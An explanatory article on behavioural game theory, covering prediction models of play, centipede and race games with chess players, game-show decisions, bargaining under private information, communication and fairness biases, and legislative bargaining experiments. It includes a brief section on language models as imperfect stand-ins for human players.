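The published article gives Nash equilibrium 22% instead of 24%, but both figures overstate its accuracy. The 24% measures only the share of variation explained. Judged by the size of its errors, Nash equilibrium does worse than random guessing and would score below zero, partly because it usually predicts that everyone will make the same choice. If 70% of people choose the equilibrium action, the theory is right about the majority, but its prediction of 100% is off by 30 points, while a guess of 50% is off by only 20.

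The network's error on these data is close to the smallest that any model could achieve. With about 39 choices per game, even a model that predicted the true share exactly would miss the observed share by six or seven points on average, because of chance in who played.

Level-k relaxes the assumption that players' beliefs are correct, while quantal response equilibrium relaxes the assumption that they choose without mistakes. With noise and risk aversion in both, the two models score within a few points of each other in the table. If the quantal response model also lets players misjudge how noisy their opponents are, it reaches 86%, the same as level 2. In games this small, most of the improvement over Nash equilibrium comes from assuming that people choose inconsistently and underestimate one another. The number of steps of reasoning the model allows matters much less.

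### Harder games, noisier choices

Fixing a model's parameters means assuming that people are equally error-prone in every game. Zhu and colleagues instead used a neural network to set the parameters for each game from its payoffs. These parameters were how precisely players respond to payoffs, how precise they think their opponents are, and how many steps they reason. The usual formulas then turned these values into predictions. When only players' own precision varied, the level-1 model rose from 82% to 91%. When beliefs about opponents' precision also varied, a level-2 model reached 96%. Varying the number of steps added only one more point.

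Haile and colleagues showed that a model can fit any data if its assumptions about mistakes are loose enough. Two things suggest that this success isn't just a result of such flexibility. First, with beliefs held fixed, changing a player's precision can move her anywhere from choosing at random to always choosing the action she thinks is better, but it can't make her prefer the worse one. Second, the network had to set the parameters for games it had never seen. In a follow-up with 1,008 new participants and 500 new games, the model trained on the original games missed by only about nine points.

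In the level-2 model, players' own precision averaged 9.3, while the precision they attributed to opponents averaged 1.1. People behaved as if they thought their opponents were choosing almost at random. This fits the overconfidence that Camerer and colleagues built into their cognitive hierarchy model. It also explains why a level-1 model, in which players expect opponents to choose completely at random, does so well.

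Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of a game that go with low precision and combined the most useful ones into an index of complexity. Games were easier when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were harder when reaching equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when payoffs varied more, and when the two actions were hard to compare. In the game above, for example, A beats B by 15 points if the opponent chooses D and loses to it by 17 if the opponent chooses C. The average gap is 16 points, but the two actions' average payoffs differ by only one point because the other 15 cancel out. If one action is better whatever the opponent does, nothing cancels and the comparison is easy.

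People took longer over games that scored higher on the index. In the follow-up, they were also less sure that they had made the best choice. Both correlations are weak, between 0.21 and 0.24, and the features explain only a third of the variation in precision between games. The feature with the largest weight was how far a player's best possible payoff exceeded the opponent's. It is hard to see why this gap should make a game difficult. None of these models includes a concern for fairness, so someone who passes up points to avoid getting far more than a stranger would appear to be making mistakes. The index may therefore be partly measuring social preferences rather than complexity.

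The games also represent only a narrow range of the strategic situations people face. Each has two players with two actions apiece, which leaves little room for reasoning beyond two or three steps. The generator discarded all games, such as matching pennies, that have no Nash equilibrium in definite choices. A session took ten minutes and paid $2 plus at most 50 cents, and participants had no chance to learn. Zhu and colleagues add that outside the laboratory, the payoffs, the available strategies and the opponent's intentions may all be unclear.

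The pattern is similar in chess, though the game is far more complex and its players are experts. The economist Yuval Salant and a colleague studied hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players. Players were less likely to find the best move when it was complex, and more likely to choose a bad move when it was complex. Skill and thinking time each reduced the effect, and together they reduced it more. Salant and his colleague argue that satisficing, Simon's rule of taking the first option that is good enough, predicts this pattern, while a large class of models based on maximisation does not.

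### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers hope to predict human play more cheaply by having general-purpose language models play in people's place. The results so far are discouraging. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, put six models through experiments designed for people. In one, they played rock-paper-scissors against a program that followed a simple rule based on whether it had just won or lost. People exploited one such rule and finished 25 points ahead on average, while the models finished 16 behind. Against a different rule, the models did better than people. The models used human habits, such as switching after a loss, but applied them more rigidly. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, compares fifteen studies, in which language models were usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In one,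 GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37%. Teo suggests that models recall the textbook solutions of famous games instead of working them out under human limits. Teo proposes tests of this hypothesis but does not run them. It fits one of the fifteen studies, in which models with stronger reasoning moved towards the theoretical solution of the ultimatum game and away from the human results. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 models and found that longer reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions. Today's models reason much better than the ones in these studies, but if Teo is right, that could make them worse at imitating people. Zhu and colleagues' network predicted human choices well because they had trained it on human choices in the same kind of game.

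### Chess players and a growing pot of money

Critics of laboratory evidence say that people would play the equilibrium if the money mattered or if they had more practice. Experimenters have often tested this with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot or pass. *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) used a version with six turns.

| Game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
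|---|---|---|
| First player takes on turn 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Second player takes on turn 2 | $2 | $8 |
| First player takes on turn 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Second player takes on turn 4 | $8 | $32 |
| First player takes on turn 5 | $64 | $16 |
| Second player takes on turn 6 | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody takes | $256 | $64 |

On turn 6 the second player would rather have $128 than $64, so she takes. The first player foresees this on turn 5 and takes $64 instead of waiting for $32. The same reasoning applies on every earlier turn, so selfish players with correct beliefs end the game at once with $4 and $1, although they could have had $256 and $64.

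In the first experiment, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, found that students hardly ever took the money at once. According to *The Centipede Game*, a page on the university teaching site EconPort, the first player did so in 7% of games with four turns and 1% of games with six. Higher payoffs raised the figure to 15%, which is closer to equilibrium, but 85% of first players still passed.

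Passing can be the best response even for a selfish player, as Healy's subjects showed. In the game above, a first player who passes gets $2 if the second player takes, and can take $16 on his next turn if the second player passes. Passing pays more on average than taking $4 immediately as long as the second player passes more than one time in seven (2 × 6/7 + 16 × 1/7 = 4). McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results by supposing that players believe there is a small chance that the other is an altruist who likes to pass. Selfish players then also pass early on, and become more likely to take as the pot grows.

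Chess players are practised at reasoning backwards, so the theory should be most likely to predict their choices correctly. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of highly ranked players ended the centipede game on the first move when they faced one another, and that every grandmaster did so. Students who played against chess players also moved towards the equilibrium. Palacios-Huerta and Volij explain that chess players know how to reason backwards and trust each other to do it too.

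Levitt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments and got almost the opposite result. Only 3.9% of games ended on the first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first took the $4. The same people also played a game called race to 100, which tests backward reasoning without involving trust or generosity. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent must then leave it between 91 and 99. The same reasoning applies to 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win by bringing the total to the next multiple of ten on each turn. Nearly 60% of the chess players found this solution. None of those who found it stopped at the first move of the centipede game, and they passed about 84% of the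 time, as often as those who had no idea how to solve the race.

So the chess players who passed did reason backwards, but they made a different guess about what the other person would do. A small difference in that guess is enough to change the best choice. A grandmaster who thinks that one opponent in ten will pass should take the $4, and one who thinks that one in five will pass should not. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew that they were facing other chess players. Levitt and colleagues' players didn't know who their opponents were, though most of them probably assumed they were chess players too. This difference probably doesn't account for the gap between 69% and 3.9%, which nobody has explained convincingly.

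Skill at reasoning backwards also transferred badly from one game to another. Levitt and colleagues changed the race so that players could add any number from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 9. The winning totals are then 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and the first player can always win. The same reasoning solves both versions, but players behaved quite differently in them.

### A wheel worth thousands

Choices in the centipede game depend on trust as well as reasoning, and the prizes are modest. The game show *The Price Is Right* avoids both problems. In a study whose final version appeared in March 2026, Klein Teeselink and colleagues analysed 10,071 rounds of its Showcase Showdown, in which three contestants take turns to spin a wheel marked in fives from 5 to 100. After one spin, a contestant can stop or spin again and add the two numbers. Whoever comes closest to 100 without going over advances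 to a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars on average.

The right choice depends on how many rivals have yet to spin. In most seasons, the first contestant should spin again with anything below 70. The second contestant, if she has already beaten the first, can stop at 55 or 60 because only one rival remains. So a first contestant who has spun 65 should spin again, even though the second spin will take her over 100 and eliminate her 13 times in 20.

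Nearly all the first contestants' mistakes were stopping too early, whereas the second contestants stopped too early about as often as they spun when they should have stopped. Klein Teeselink and colleagues compared three explanations. Random mistakes, modelled with quantal response, accounted for most of the second contestants' errors but not for the first contestants' tendency to stop too early. People may also prefer being overtaken to knocking themselves out, but a model with this preference fitted the first contestants better and the second contestants worse. A model in which some people think only about the next rival fitted both. Such a person plays correctly when she spins second, because only one rival is left, but when she spins first she stops on a score that would be good enough against a single opponent.

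About 41% of contestants fitted this description, and the share fell steadily from 65% in the earliest quarter of the data to 18% in the latest. Contestants play the wheel only once or twice in their lives, so they must have learned mostly from watching others on television. The improvement was large but took four decades, even though the programme was popular and viewers could see every mistake.

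The same show also provides evidence on whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory. In another of its games, four contestants guess the price of a product one after another, and the closest guess that is not too high wins. The last contestant can see the other guesses, so she should bid either a dollar more than one of them or, if she thinks they are all too high, one dollar. *Bidding behavior in the price is right game* reports a laboratory version in which participants made mistakes similar to those of the television contestants. At least in this case, people did no worse in the laboratory than on television, where they were playing for real prizes.

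### When a few people decide the outcome

Theorists have always expected strict rationality to work in markets. Güth's responders turned down money, but the market with nine competing proposers reached the outcome expected if everyone were selfish, even though the same kind of people took part in both. Camerer and Fehr, in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, argue that the result depends on the incentives one group of players creates for the others. A minority can set the outcome for everyone if its behaviour gives the majority an incentive to do the same.

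Incentives can reduce or amplify the effect of mistakes, just as they can with tastes. Suppose 100 people can enter a market that has room for 30, and 40 of them decide by tossing a coin. About 20 of those 40 enter. The other 60 reason correctly that there is room for ten more, so ten of them enter and the total is 30, the same as if everyone had been rational. In this game, people who expect others to enter have a reason to stay out, so the players who think carefully offset the errors of those who don't. But if 80 people toss coins, about 40 enter, and the market is too full even if the other 20 all stay out.

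In the guessing game the incentives work the other way, because the best guess is higher when others guess higher. Suppose half of the players guess 50 on average, and the other half are careful players who know this. The careful players should guess 25, which is two-thirds of the whole group's average of 37.5, even though they know that the equilibrium is 0. If only a tenth of the players guess 50, the rest should still guess about 8. So even 90 careful players out of 100 cannot produce the equilibrium outcome in the guessing game, although 60 out of 100 were enough in the entry game.

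The same reasoning applies to selfishness. Among nine competing proposers, two selfish ones are enough to bid up the price. In the public-good game, a few selfish players can end cooperation, and a few people willing to punish can sustain it. In the centipede game, a small minority of altruists can keep selfish players cooperating until the pot is large.

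## Why do negotiators sometimes do better, and sometimes worse, than the theory predicts?

In most of the bargaining experiments so far, both players knew how much money there was to divide, but outside the laboratory people usually don't. The owner of a used car knows the lowest price she would accept but not the highest price the buyer would pay, and the buyer knows only his own limit. This private information gives both sides a reason to bluff, and if they bluff too much they miss a deal that would have suited both. Employers and unions face the same problem, as do states deciding whether to fight.

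Game theory predicts how many mutually beneficial deals people should miss, and experimenters can test whether they miss more or fewer. To do this, they measure efficiency, the share of the possible gains from agreement that the parties achieve. Bazerman, Gibbons and colleagues (1998) note in *Can negotiators outperform game theory?* that negotiators mostly do worse than the theory predicts, but that under certain conditions they do better, even with a stranger they will never meet again.

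### Sealed offers

In the standard model, an object is worth v to the buyer and costs the seller c. Both v and c are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer knows only v while the seller knows only c. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller writes down an asking price, without seeing each other's. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise both get nothing.

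If the buyer and seller both wrote down their true values, they would trade whenever the buyer's value was higher and would achieve all the possible gains. But if one side is honest, the other can gain by misstating their value. Suppose the seller always asks what the object costs her, and the buyer's value is 0.9. If he bids 0.9, he gets the object 90% of the time at an average price of 0.675, so his expected profit is 0.9 × 0.225 ≈ 0.20. If he bids 0.6, he gets it only 60% of the time, but the average price falls to 0.45 and his expected profit rises to 0.27.

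In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out an equilibrium for this game in which offers rise in a straight line with people's values. Suppose that the seller's asking prices are spread evenly upwards from a lowest price L. If the buyer bids b, his chance of trading is proportional to b − L, and the price he pays averages (3b + L)/4. He therefore chooses b to maximise

(b − L) · (v − (3b + L)/4), which gives b = 2v/3 + L/3.

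The seller's problem is the mirror image. If H is the highest bid a buyer makes, she should ask 2c/3 + H/3. The two rules are consistent with each other only if L is 1/4 and H is 3/4, so in equilibrium

- the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12
- the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4

The bid reaches the asking price only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.48, and a seller with a cost of 0.5 asks 0.58. They don't trade, although both would have gained from trading at 0.55.

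Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but in equilibrium only 9 pairs in 32 trade, so 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. The failed deals are those with the least to gain, where the buyer's value is only a little above the seller's cost. The possible gains average 1/6 per pair, and the gains in equilibrium average 9/64, or about 84% of the possible total.

### What the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

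Several rounds of offers, or a conversation, cannot completely solve the problem with sealed offers. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no set of rules has an equilibrium in which people trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Their theorem applies when each side knows only its own value, neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worth making, nobody forces them to take part and no outsider contributes money. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, no equilibrium under any rules can achieve more than the same 27/32 of the possible gains from trade.

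Getting both sides to make honest offers requires money from outside the deal. Suppose the buyer pays whatever the seller asked, and the seller receives whatever the buyer bid. Each person's own offer then decides only whether the trade happens, so the best offer is the true value. But the seller receives more than the buyer pays, and an outsider would have to supply the difference, which equals the whole gain from the trade.

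In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (2012), Parco and Murphy tested a payment rule of this kind, with the experimenters supplying the subsidy. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, James Parco and Amnon Rapoport had described the subsidy as a bonus added to the ordinary profit. Students agreed more often than they did without a bonus, but much less often than the theory predicted, because they kept shading their offers (bidding less than their value or asking more than their cost). Parco and Murphy suspected that the students hadn't understood the formula, so they rewrote the instructions to say that a buyer would earn his value minus the seller's offer, and a seller would earn the buyer's offer minus her cost. Forty students played 50 rounds under the new instructions, and they still shaded their offers. Shading could only lose them money under these rules, so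 greed can't explain it. They were probably applying a habit from ordinary bargaining, where shading can be profitable.

The theorem applies to equilibria among people who care only about their own gain, so negotiators can beat the 84% if they are more honest than is best for themselves.

### What people offer when they can't talk

When people make sealed offers without talking first, their behaviour on average looks much like the linear equilibrium. In the eight experiments of Radner and Schotter's *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989), participants achieved a large part of the possible gains and roughly followed linear rules. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports good agreement with the equilibrium over 50 rounds. The match was less close in Sopher and Sopher's *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete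 Information* (2012), where participants with values from 0 to 100 achieved 73% of the gains, against the theoretical maximum of 84%.

A mix of players who reason only one or two steps ahead can produce the same average offers as the equilibrium. A level-1 buyer who values the item at v thinks asking prices are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so he bids 2v/3. A level-2 buyer expects a level-1 seller, who never asks less than 1/3, so he bids 2v/3 + 1/9. If a quarter of buyers are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, the average bid is 2v/3 + 1/12, which is the equilibrium bid. The same mix of sellers produces the equilibrium asking price on average.

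Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, used a game that separates the two explanations. The seller's cost was either 10 or 70 and the buyer's value either 30 or 90. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes a continuous range of values, and the game has an equilibrium in which every worthwhile deal goes through. In that equilibrium, low-cost sellers and low-value buyers name 30, while high-cost sellers and high-value buyers name 70.

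Participants did not play this equilibrium. They responded to incentives to some extent and moved their offers towards those that would have earned the most in earlier rounds. Possajennikov and Saran reproduced most of the pattern with a learning model in which players start at level 1 or 2. They also told some participants that they might face a computer program that always named its true value. In theory, any chance of meeting such a program rules out the fully efficient equilibrium, because a strategic player can gain by exploiting the program. But the programs didn't reduce efficiency, since nobody had been playing that equilibrium.

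### What talking adds

Under standard assumptions, conversation should not help much, and the theorem's limit holds however much people talk. Negotiators can say anything and nobody can check it, so a selfish buyer will understate what the object is worth to him, and a selfish seller will not believe him.

In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003), buyers and sellers submitted sealed offers after talking face to face, after exchanging written messages, or without communicating. Those who could communicate achieved 98% of the possible gains. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) also found that people did better than any equilibrium when they could communicate beforehand, especially face to face.

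Valley and colleagues traced the improvement to pairs who settled on a single price that reflected both people's values. The buyer with a value of 0.6 and the seller with a cost of 0.5 can tell each other these numbers, or just agree on 0.55. Both then write down 0.55 and the deal goes through, because neither has to guess how far the other will shade. A selfish buyer would claim a value of 0.52, so this works only if enough people are honest. McGinn and colleagues explain the honesty by reciprocity, since people who hear the other side's number tend to share their own.

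Trust affects whether communication makes bargaining more efficient. In *Trust and Truth* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2009), pairs of anonymous participants played a prisoner's dilemma before bargaining with each other. Communication made bargaining much more efficient when both had cooperated, but had no significant effect if one of them had defected. People who had cooperated also lied more about their valuations to partners who had defected than to partners who had cooperated. A general dislike of lying is a difficult way to explain this, because their honesty depended on how their partner had treated them.

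Talking doesn't always raise efficiency to nearly 100%. In Possajennikov and Saran's game, where an equilibrium could have achieved all the gains, face-to-face conversation helped, but some gains were still lost because some participants misrepresented their values and then could not agree on a price. Sopher and Sopher let people type messages to each other. Participants who chatted before learning their values achieved 81% of the gains, compared with 73% without chat. Those who chatted after learning them achieved only 70%. Among pairs who could have gained from trading, the average bid was 43 and the average asking price 61, compared with 49 and 53 without chat, so conversation seems to have made people bargain harder. Each version had only one session of about 20 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

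Sopher and Sopher also offered a formal agreement under which both sides' values would be revealed and the gain split equally. Pairs who could sign up before learning their values achieved 87%, more than the theorem's maximum. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about people who already have private information when they start bargaining and never have to reveal it. Pairs who already knew their values achieved only 82%, because a buyer with a high value expects to do better by hiding it than by sharing the gain.

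### Messages on eBay and bargaining through a screen

The participants in these experiments bargained over small sums. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) studied sales on eBay's German site, where buyers can offer less than the listed price and the two sides can exchange counter-offers. Until May 23, 2016, they could send only numbers. After that date, buyers using the website could add a message of up to 250 characters, but those using the mobile app could not. The app users served as a comparison group, which helped separate the effect of messages from anything else that changed that month. The study covered 3.3 million negotiations over eight weeks, for items with an average asking price of about $100.

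About 44% of negotiations ended in a sale. Among bargainers who used messages, the chance of a sale rose by eight percentage points, so negotiations broke down 14% less often. The effect grew over the first four weeks. Many sellers bargained repeatedly, and sellers' messages gradually became more alike. Most buyers appeared only once, and their messages showed no such change. Messages like those of experienced sellers were more likely to lead to a sale. Explanations based on costs seemed to work, and too much friendliness could backfire.

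We can't compare this with the 84%, because nobody knows what the items were worth to the buyers and sellers. Some of the failed negotiations may have been between people who had nothing to gain from trading. Only about 6% of negotiations on the website involved a message, so the result is also weak evidence about bargainers who chose not to write. Still, it supports the laboratory finding in a market where people were spending their own money.

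Text is a poor substitute for meeting in person, even when there is no private information. *Behind the Screens* (Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues, 2023) adapted an experiment that Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer designed in the 1980s to test the Coase theorem, which says that people with clear rights, full information and no costs of bargaining will reach an efficient agreement whoever holds the rights. One of the two players, the controller, may choose an outcome from a list without the other's consent. One of Hoffman and Spitzer's lists included an outcome that gave her $11 and the other player nothing, and another that gave her $4 and him $10. The second is worth $3 more in total, so if he pays her between $7 and $10 to choose it, neither is worse off than under the first.

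In Hoffman and Spitzer's first study, 95% of pairs chose the efficient outcome, the one with the largest total. But some controllers, the players who could choose an outcome alone, accepted less than they could have taken, often in order to divide the money equally. Backstrom and colleagues had some pairs bargain face to face and others by text chat. Efficient decisions were 22.5 percentage points less common by chat, and controllers were more than four times as likely to put their own earnings first. Players without control often proposed divisions that would have cost the controllers money, and the controllers refused and took their best outcome alone. With experience, the players without control learned to ask for less. In the later rounds, about 80% of decisions by chat were efficient, compared with nearly all face to face.

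Backstrom and colleagues suggest that controllers preferred the money all along and shared it in person to avoid an unpleasant scene. If they had cared about the other player's earnings, bargaining through a screen should not have changed their choices so much. But people may care more about somebody they can see, so this inference is uncertain. Purely selfish players could have reached the efficient agreement in every round. Those who bargained by chat missed it because one side asked for a fair share and the other refused to pay for fairness. Other experiments comparing in-person and online bargaining have had mixed results, and Rachel Croson found no loss of efficiency online in 1999.

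### Waiting for the deadline

A union that doesn't know a firm's profits can't tell whether a low wage offer is honest. In the standard theory, strikes happen because the only way a firm can convince the union that it can't pay more is to endure one. In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019) tested this idea with 110 students in California. Each pair divided one of six equally likely sums from $1 to $6, and only one of the two players knew the amount. They bargained over the other player's share by moving markers on a screen, and both got nothing if they hadn't agreed within ten seconds.

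Pairs can't always agree in equilibrium. If they did, an informed player with $6 would pretend to have $1 and hand over 50 cents. Small sums must therefore end in disagreement more often than large ones, to make pretending risky. In one equilibrium, the players split the money equally whenever they agree. They always agree on $6, but on $5 only six times in seven. An informed player with $6 can then offer $3 and keep $3 for certain, or pretend to have $5, offer $2.50 and have a 6/7 chance of keeping $3.50, which is also worth $3 on average. In another equilibrium, the uninformed player never gets more than $2, even when the sum is $5 or $6. This is less fair but more efficient, because the players never disagree over sums of $4 or more.

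| Sum | Pairs who agree, efficient equilibrium | Pairs who agree, equal-split equilibrium | Pairs who agreed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 29% | 42% |
| $2 | 60% | 43% | 48% |
| $3 | 80% | 57% | 54% |
| $4 | 100% | 71% | 69% |
| $5 | 100% | 86% | 73% |
| $6 | 100% | 100% | 81% |

Agreement became more common as the sum grew, which the theory predicts even for bargaining with hardly any rules. But participants earned only 68% of the available money, compared with 76% in the equal-split equilibrium and 90% in the efficient one. They failed to agree on 19% of the $6 sums, where both equilibria predict agreement every time.

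More than half of the deals came in the last two seconds. Alvin Roth and colleagues reported the same pattern in 1988 in experiments where both sides had full information. Many people wait because the other side may give way first, and some wait too long to reach a deal. Some of the failures in Camerer and colleagues' game may have been slips rather than stubbornness, because players had only ten seconds and the two markers had to meet at least a second and a half before the end. But the players' early moves predicted which pairs would fail about as accurately as the sum at stake did, and the two together predicted it better still. How people bargain therefore affects the result in ways that neither equilibrium describes.

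### Focal points

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that when a game has several equilibria, players often arrive at the same one by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The only advantage of that place and time is that each person expects the other to think of them too.

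Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden later asked students to name a flower. About a third said "rose" when they were free to name any flower, and about two thirds did when they were paid to match someone else's answer. People trying to match a stranger therefore look for the answer that the stranger would also look for, rather than just naming their own favourite.

The usual focal point in bargaining is an equal split, which Camerer and colleagues note is also common in sharecropping contracts and wills. In their experiment, 82% of the agreements gave the uninformed player exactly half of one of the six possible sums, though often not half of the actual sum. For example, when the sum was $5 or $6, the most common payment was $2, half of $4.

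Focal points can also settle a negotiation in which people make offers freely. Andrea Isoni and colleagues had pairs divide valuable discs on a picture of a table, with some discs nearer to each player. A disc's position did not affect its value. Players mostly chose divisions that were efficient and as equal as possible, even when the positions suggested something else. When two such divisions were available, they often gave each player the nearer discs, although this made one of them richer. Focal points work less well when people disagree about which to use. In an experiment by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich, players who had coordinated easily on an obvious label often failed once one of them stood to earn $5.10 and the other $5.

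### What each side thinks is fair

Negotiators can find it harder to agree when there are two focal points instead of one. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, pairs divided points that were worth more money to one player than to the other. Suppose a point is worth 5 cents to Ann and 20 cents to Ben, and they have 100 points to share. An equal division of the points gives Ann $2.50 and Ben $10. An equal division of the money gives Ann 80 points and Ben 20, so that each gets $4. Both rules are fair in some sense, and players tended to favour the one that paid them more. In theory every pair should have agreed, but 10–20% did not, and many of these failures came from disputes over which rule to use.

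Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein argued in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) that self-serving judgments of fairness are a major cause of failed negotiations. In their experiments with Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, pairs of people negotiated the settlement of a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Both read the same documents. If they didn't settle within half an hour, the driver had to pay the amount a judge had already chosen, and both sides lost money to legal fees. Before negotiating, each privately guessed the judge's award and earned a bonus for a good guess. Participants playing the motorcyclist nevertheless guessed thousands of dollars more than those playing the driver, and pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

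To test whether the bias caused the failures, the researchers told some pairs which side they would represent before they read the documents, and told others only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them after reading. In another experiment, some participants had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who made no list.

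Private information can't explain these failures, because both sides had the same documents. Dislike of inequality can't easily explain them either, since the roles were the same whenever people learned them. But people interpreted the evidence differently depending on when they learned their roles. In terms of strict economic rationality, they had incorrect beliefs about the judge and didn't realise that the other side could honestly believe something different.

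The same bias seems to operate in negotiations over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania, where school boards and unions justify their positions by comparing pay with that of similar districts. When Babcock and colleagues asked both sides to name the similar districts, the ones that unions named paid about $700 a year more on average than the ones that boards named. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. This agrees with the laboratory results, but it is only a correlation, and a union that is already angry may choose comparisons that support its case.

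### Missing a trade that helps both sides

Negotiators often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Movius, in *The Effectiveness of Negotiation Training*, lists this "fixed-pie" assumption among the errors that controlled experiments have found in most negotiators. It does the most damage when there are several issues to settle and the two sides have different priorities.

Suppose an employer and a new employee are negotiating pay and the right to work from home. Working from home is worth 70 points to the employee and pay is worth 30, while the employer's figures are the other way round. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points, but each gets 70 if the employee gives way on pay and the employer gives way on working from home. People who think the other side wants exactly the opposite of what they want have no reason to look for this exchange.

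Negotiators sometimes fail to get something that both sides want. If a new employee and her employer would both like her to start in June, but she thinks the employer prefers April, she may suggest May as a compromise and the employer may accept. Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec reviewed 32 experiments in which the parties agreed on at least one issue without knowing it, and found that the parties settled for something worse for both about a fifth of the time.

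Negotiators could often learn what the other side wants by asking, but people who expect a conflict are reluctant to reveal what they care about, because the other side could use it against them. In Thompson's *Information exchange in negotiation*, some participants had instructions to tell the other side their own priorities or to ask about the other side's. These negotiators understood their opponents' interests better and reached better agreements, even when only one of the two had the instructions.

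## Do committees divide money as the theory of legislative bargaining predicts?

A buyer and a seller need each other's agreement, but a committee that votes by majority can pass a proposal without the support of almost half its members. A member who holds out for a fair share may therefore be left out of the deal. Legislatures face this problem when they divide public spending, and so do parties when they form a coalition government.

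### The Baron–Ferejohn model

Most research on the subject starts from a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A committee of n members, where n is odd, has a dollar to divide. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and everybody votes on it. If a majority accepts, the game ends. If not, the money shrinks to a fraction d, the discount factor, of what it was, and a proposer is again chosen at random. With d at 0.8, every failed vote destroys a fifth of the money. Members care only about their own shares.

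To get a single prediction, theorists assume that members ignore earlier rounds, which makes the equilibrium "stationary", and that proposers choose their partners at random. All members then have the same prospects before a proposer is drawn. The first proposal passes in equilibrium, so their expected shares add up to the whole dollar and each member expects 1/n. If a proposal fails, members return to this position with less money to divide, so rejecting it is worth d/n to each of them. A member therefore accepts any offer of at least d/n.

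The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides her own. She pays d/n for each, gives the remaining members nothing, and keeps

1 − d(n − 1)/(2n).

With three members and no cost of delay (d = 1), the proposer keeps 67% and gives 33% to one partner. With five members, the proposer keeps 60% and gives 20% to each of two partners. A partner votes for this division, even though the proposer takes three times as much, because she can expect no more by refusing. If she refuses, she has one chance in five of proposing next time and getting 60%, two in five of being a partner with 20%, and two in five of getting nothing. On average that is 12% + 8%, the same 20% she was offered.

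In the two-person games with a shrinking sum, players accepted less than they wanted because delay cost them money. Here the threat of exclusion is enough, even if delay costs nothing. The threat is stronger in larger groups. In a committee of 101, the proposer keeps just over half of the money and her 50 partners get about 1% each.

According to the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), without the assumption that members ignore the past, any division of the money can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the committee is large enough and members lose little enough from delay. For example, an equal split can be an equilibrium if everyone expects the others to vote down a proposer who asks for more and leave her out of the next deal. Baron and Ferejohn thought such plans too complicated to be likely.

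### Proposers who take too little

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2002) reports the first experiment on the open-ended version of the model. Groups of five students divided $25 in each of 15 elections, and the money shrank by a fifth after each failed vote. In equilibrium the proposer keeps $17 and gives two partners $4 each.

In the early elections most proposals were close to an equal split, but with practice students learned to leave some members out. In the last five elections, 65% of proposals gave the two worst-off members no more than $2 between them. The first proposal passed in all but two of the 55 elections, and both exceptions came early. The theory correctly predicts that members will be left out and that the first proposal will pass, but proposers kept only $9–10, less than it predicts.

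Voters were partly responsible. They rejected every share below $4, and accepted about 70% of shares between $4 and $4.99 and nearly all shares of $5 or more. But hardly any proposers tried keeping $15 and giving two partners $5 each, which would have earned them over $13 on average.

A second experiment ran for 25 elections and added a graduate student who followed a program that made increasingly greedy proposals. By the end, proposers were keeping about $12. The program proposed the equilibrium division, or something very near it, in three elections, and none of the intended partners voted for it. But all three times it proposed a split of $15, $5 and $5, the proposal passed. So proposers couldn't get $17 because voters refused, but they stopped at $12, when $15 was available, only because of their own caution.

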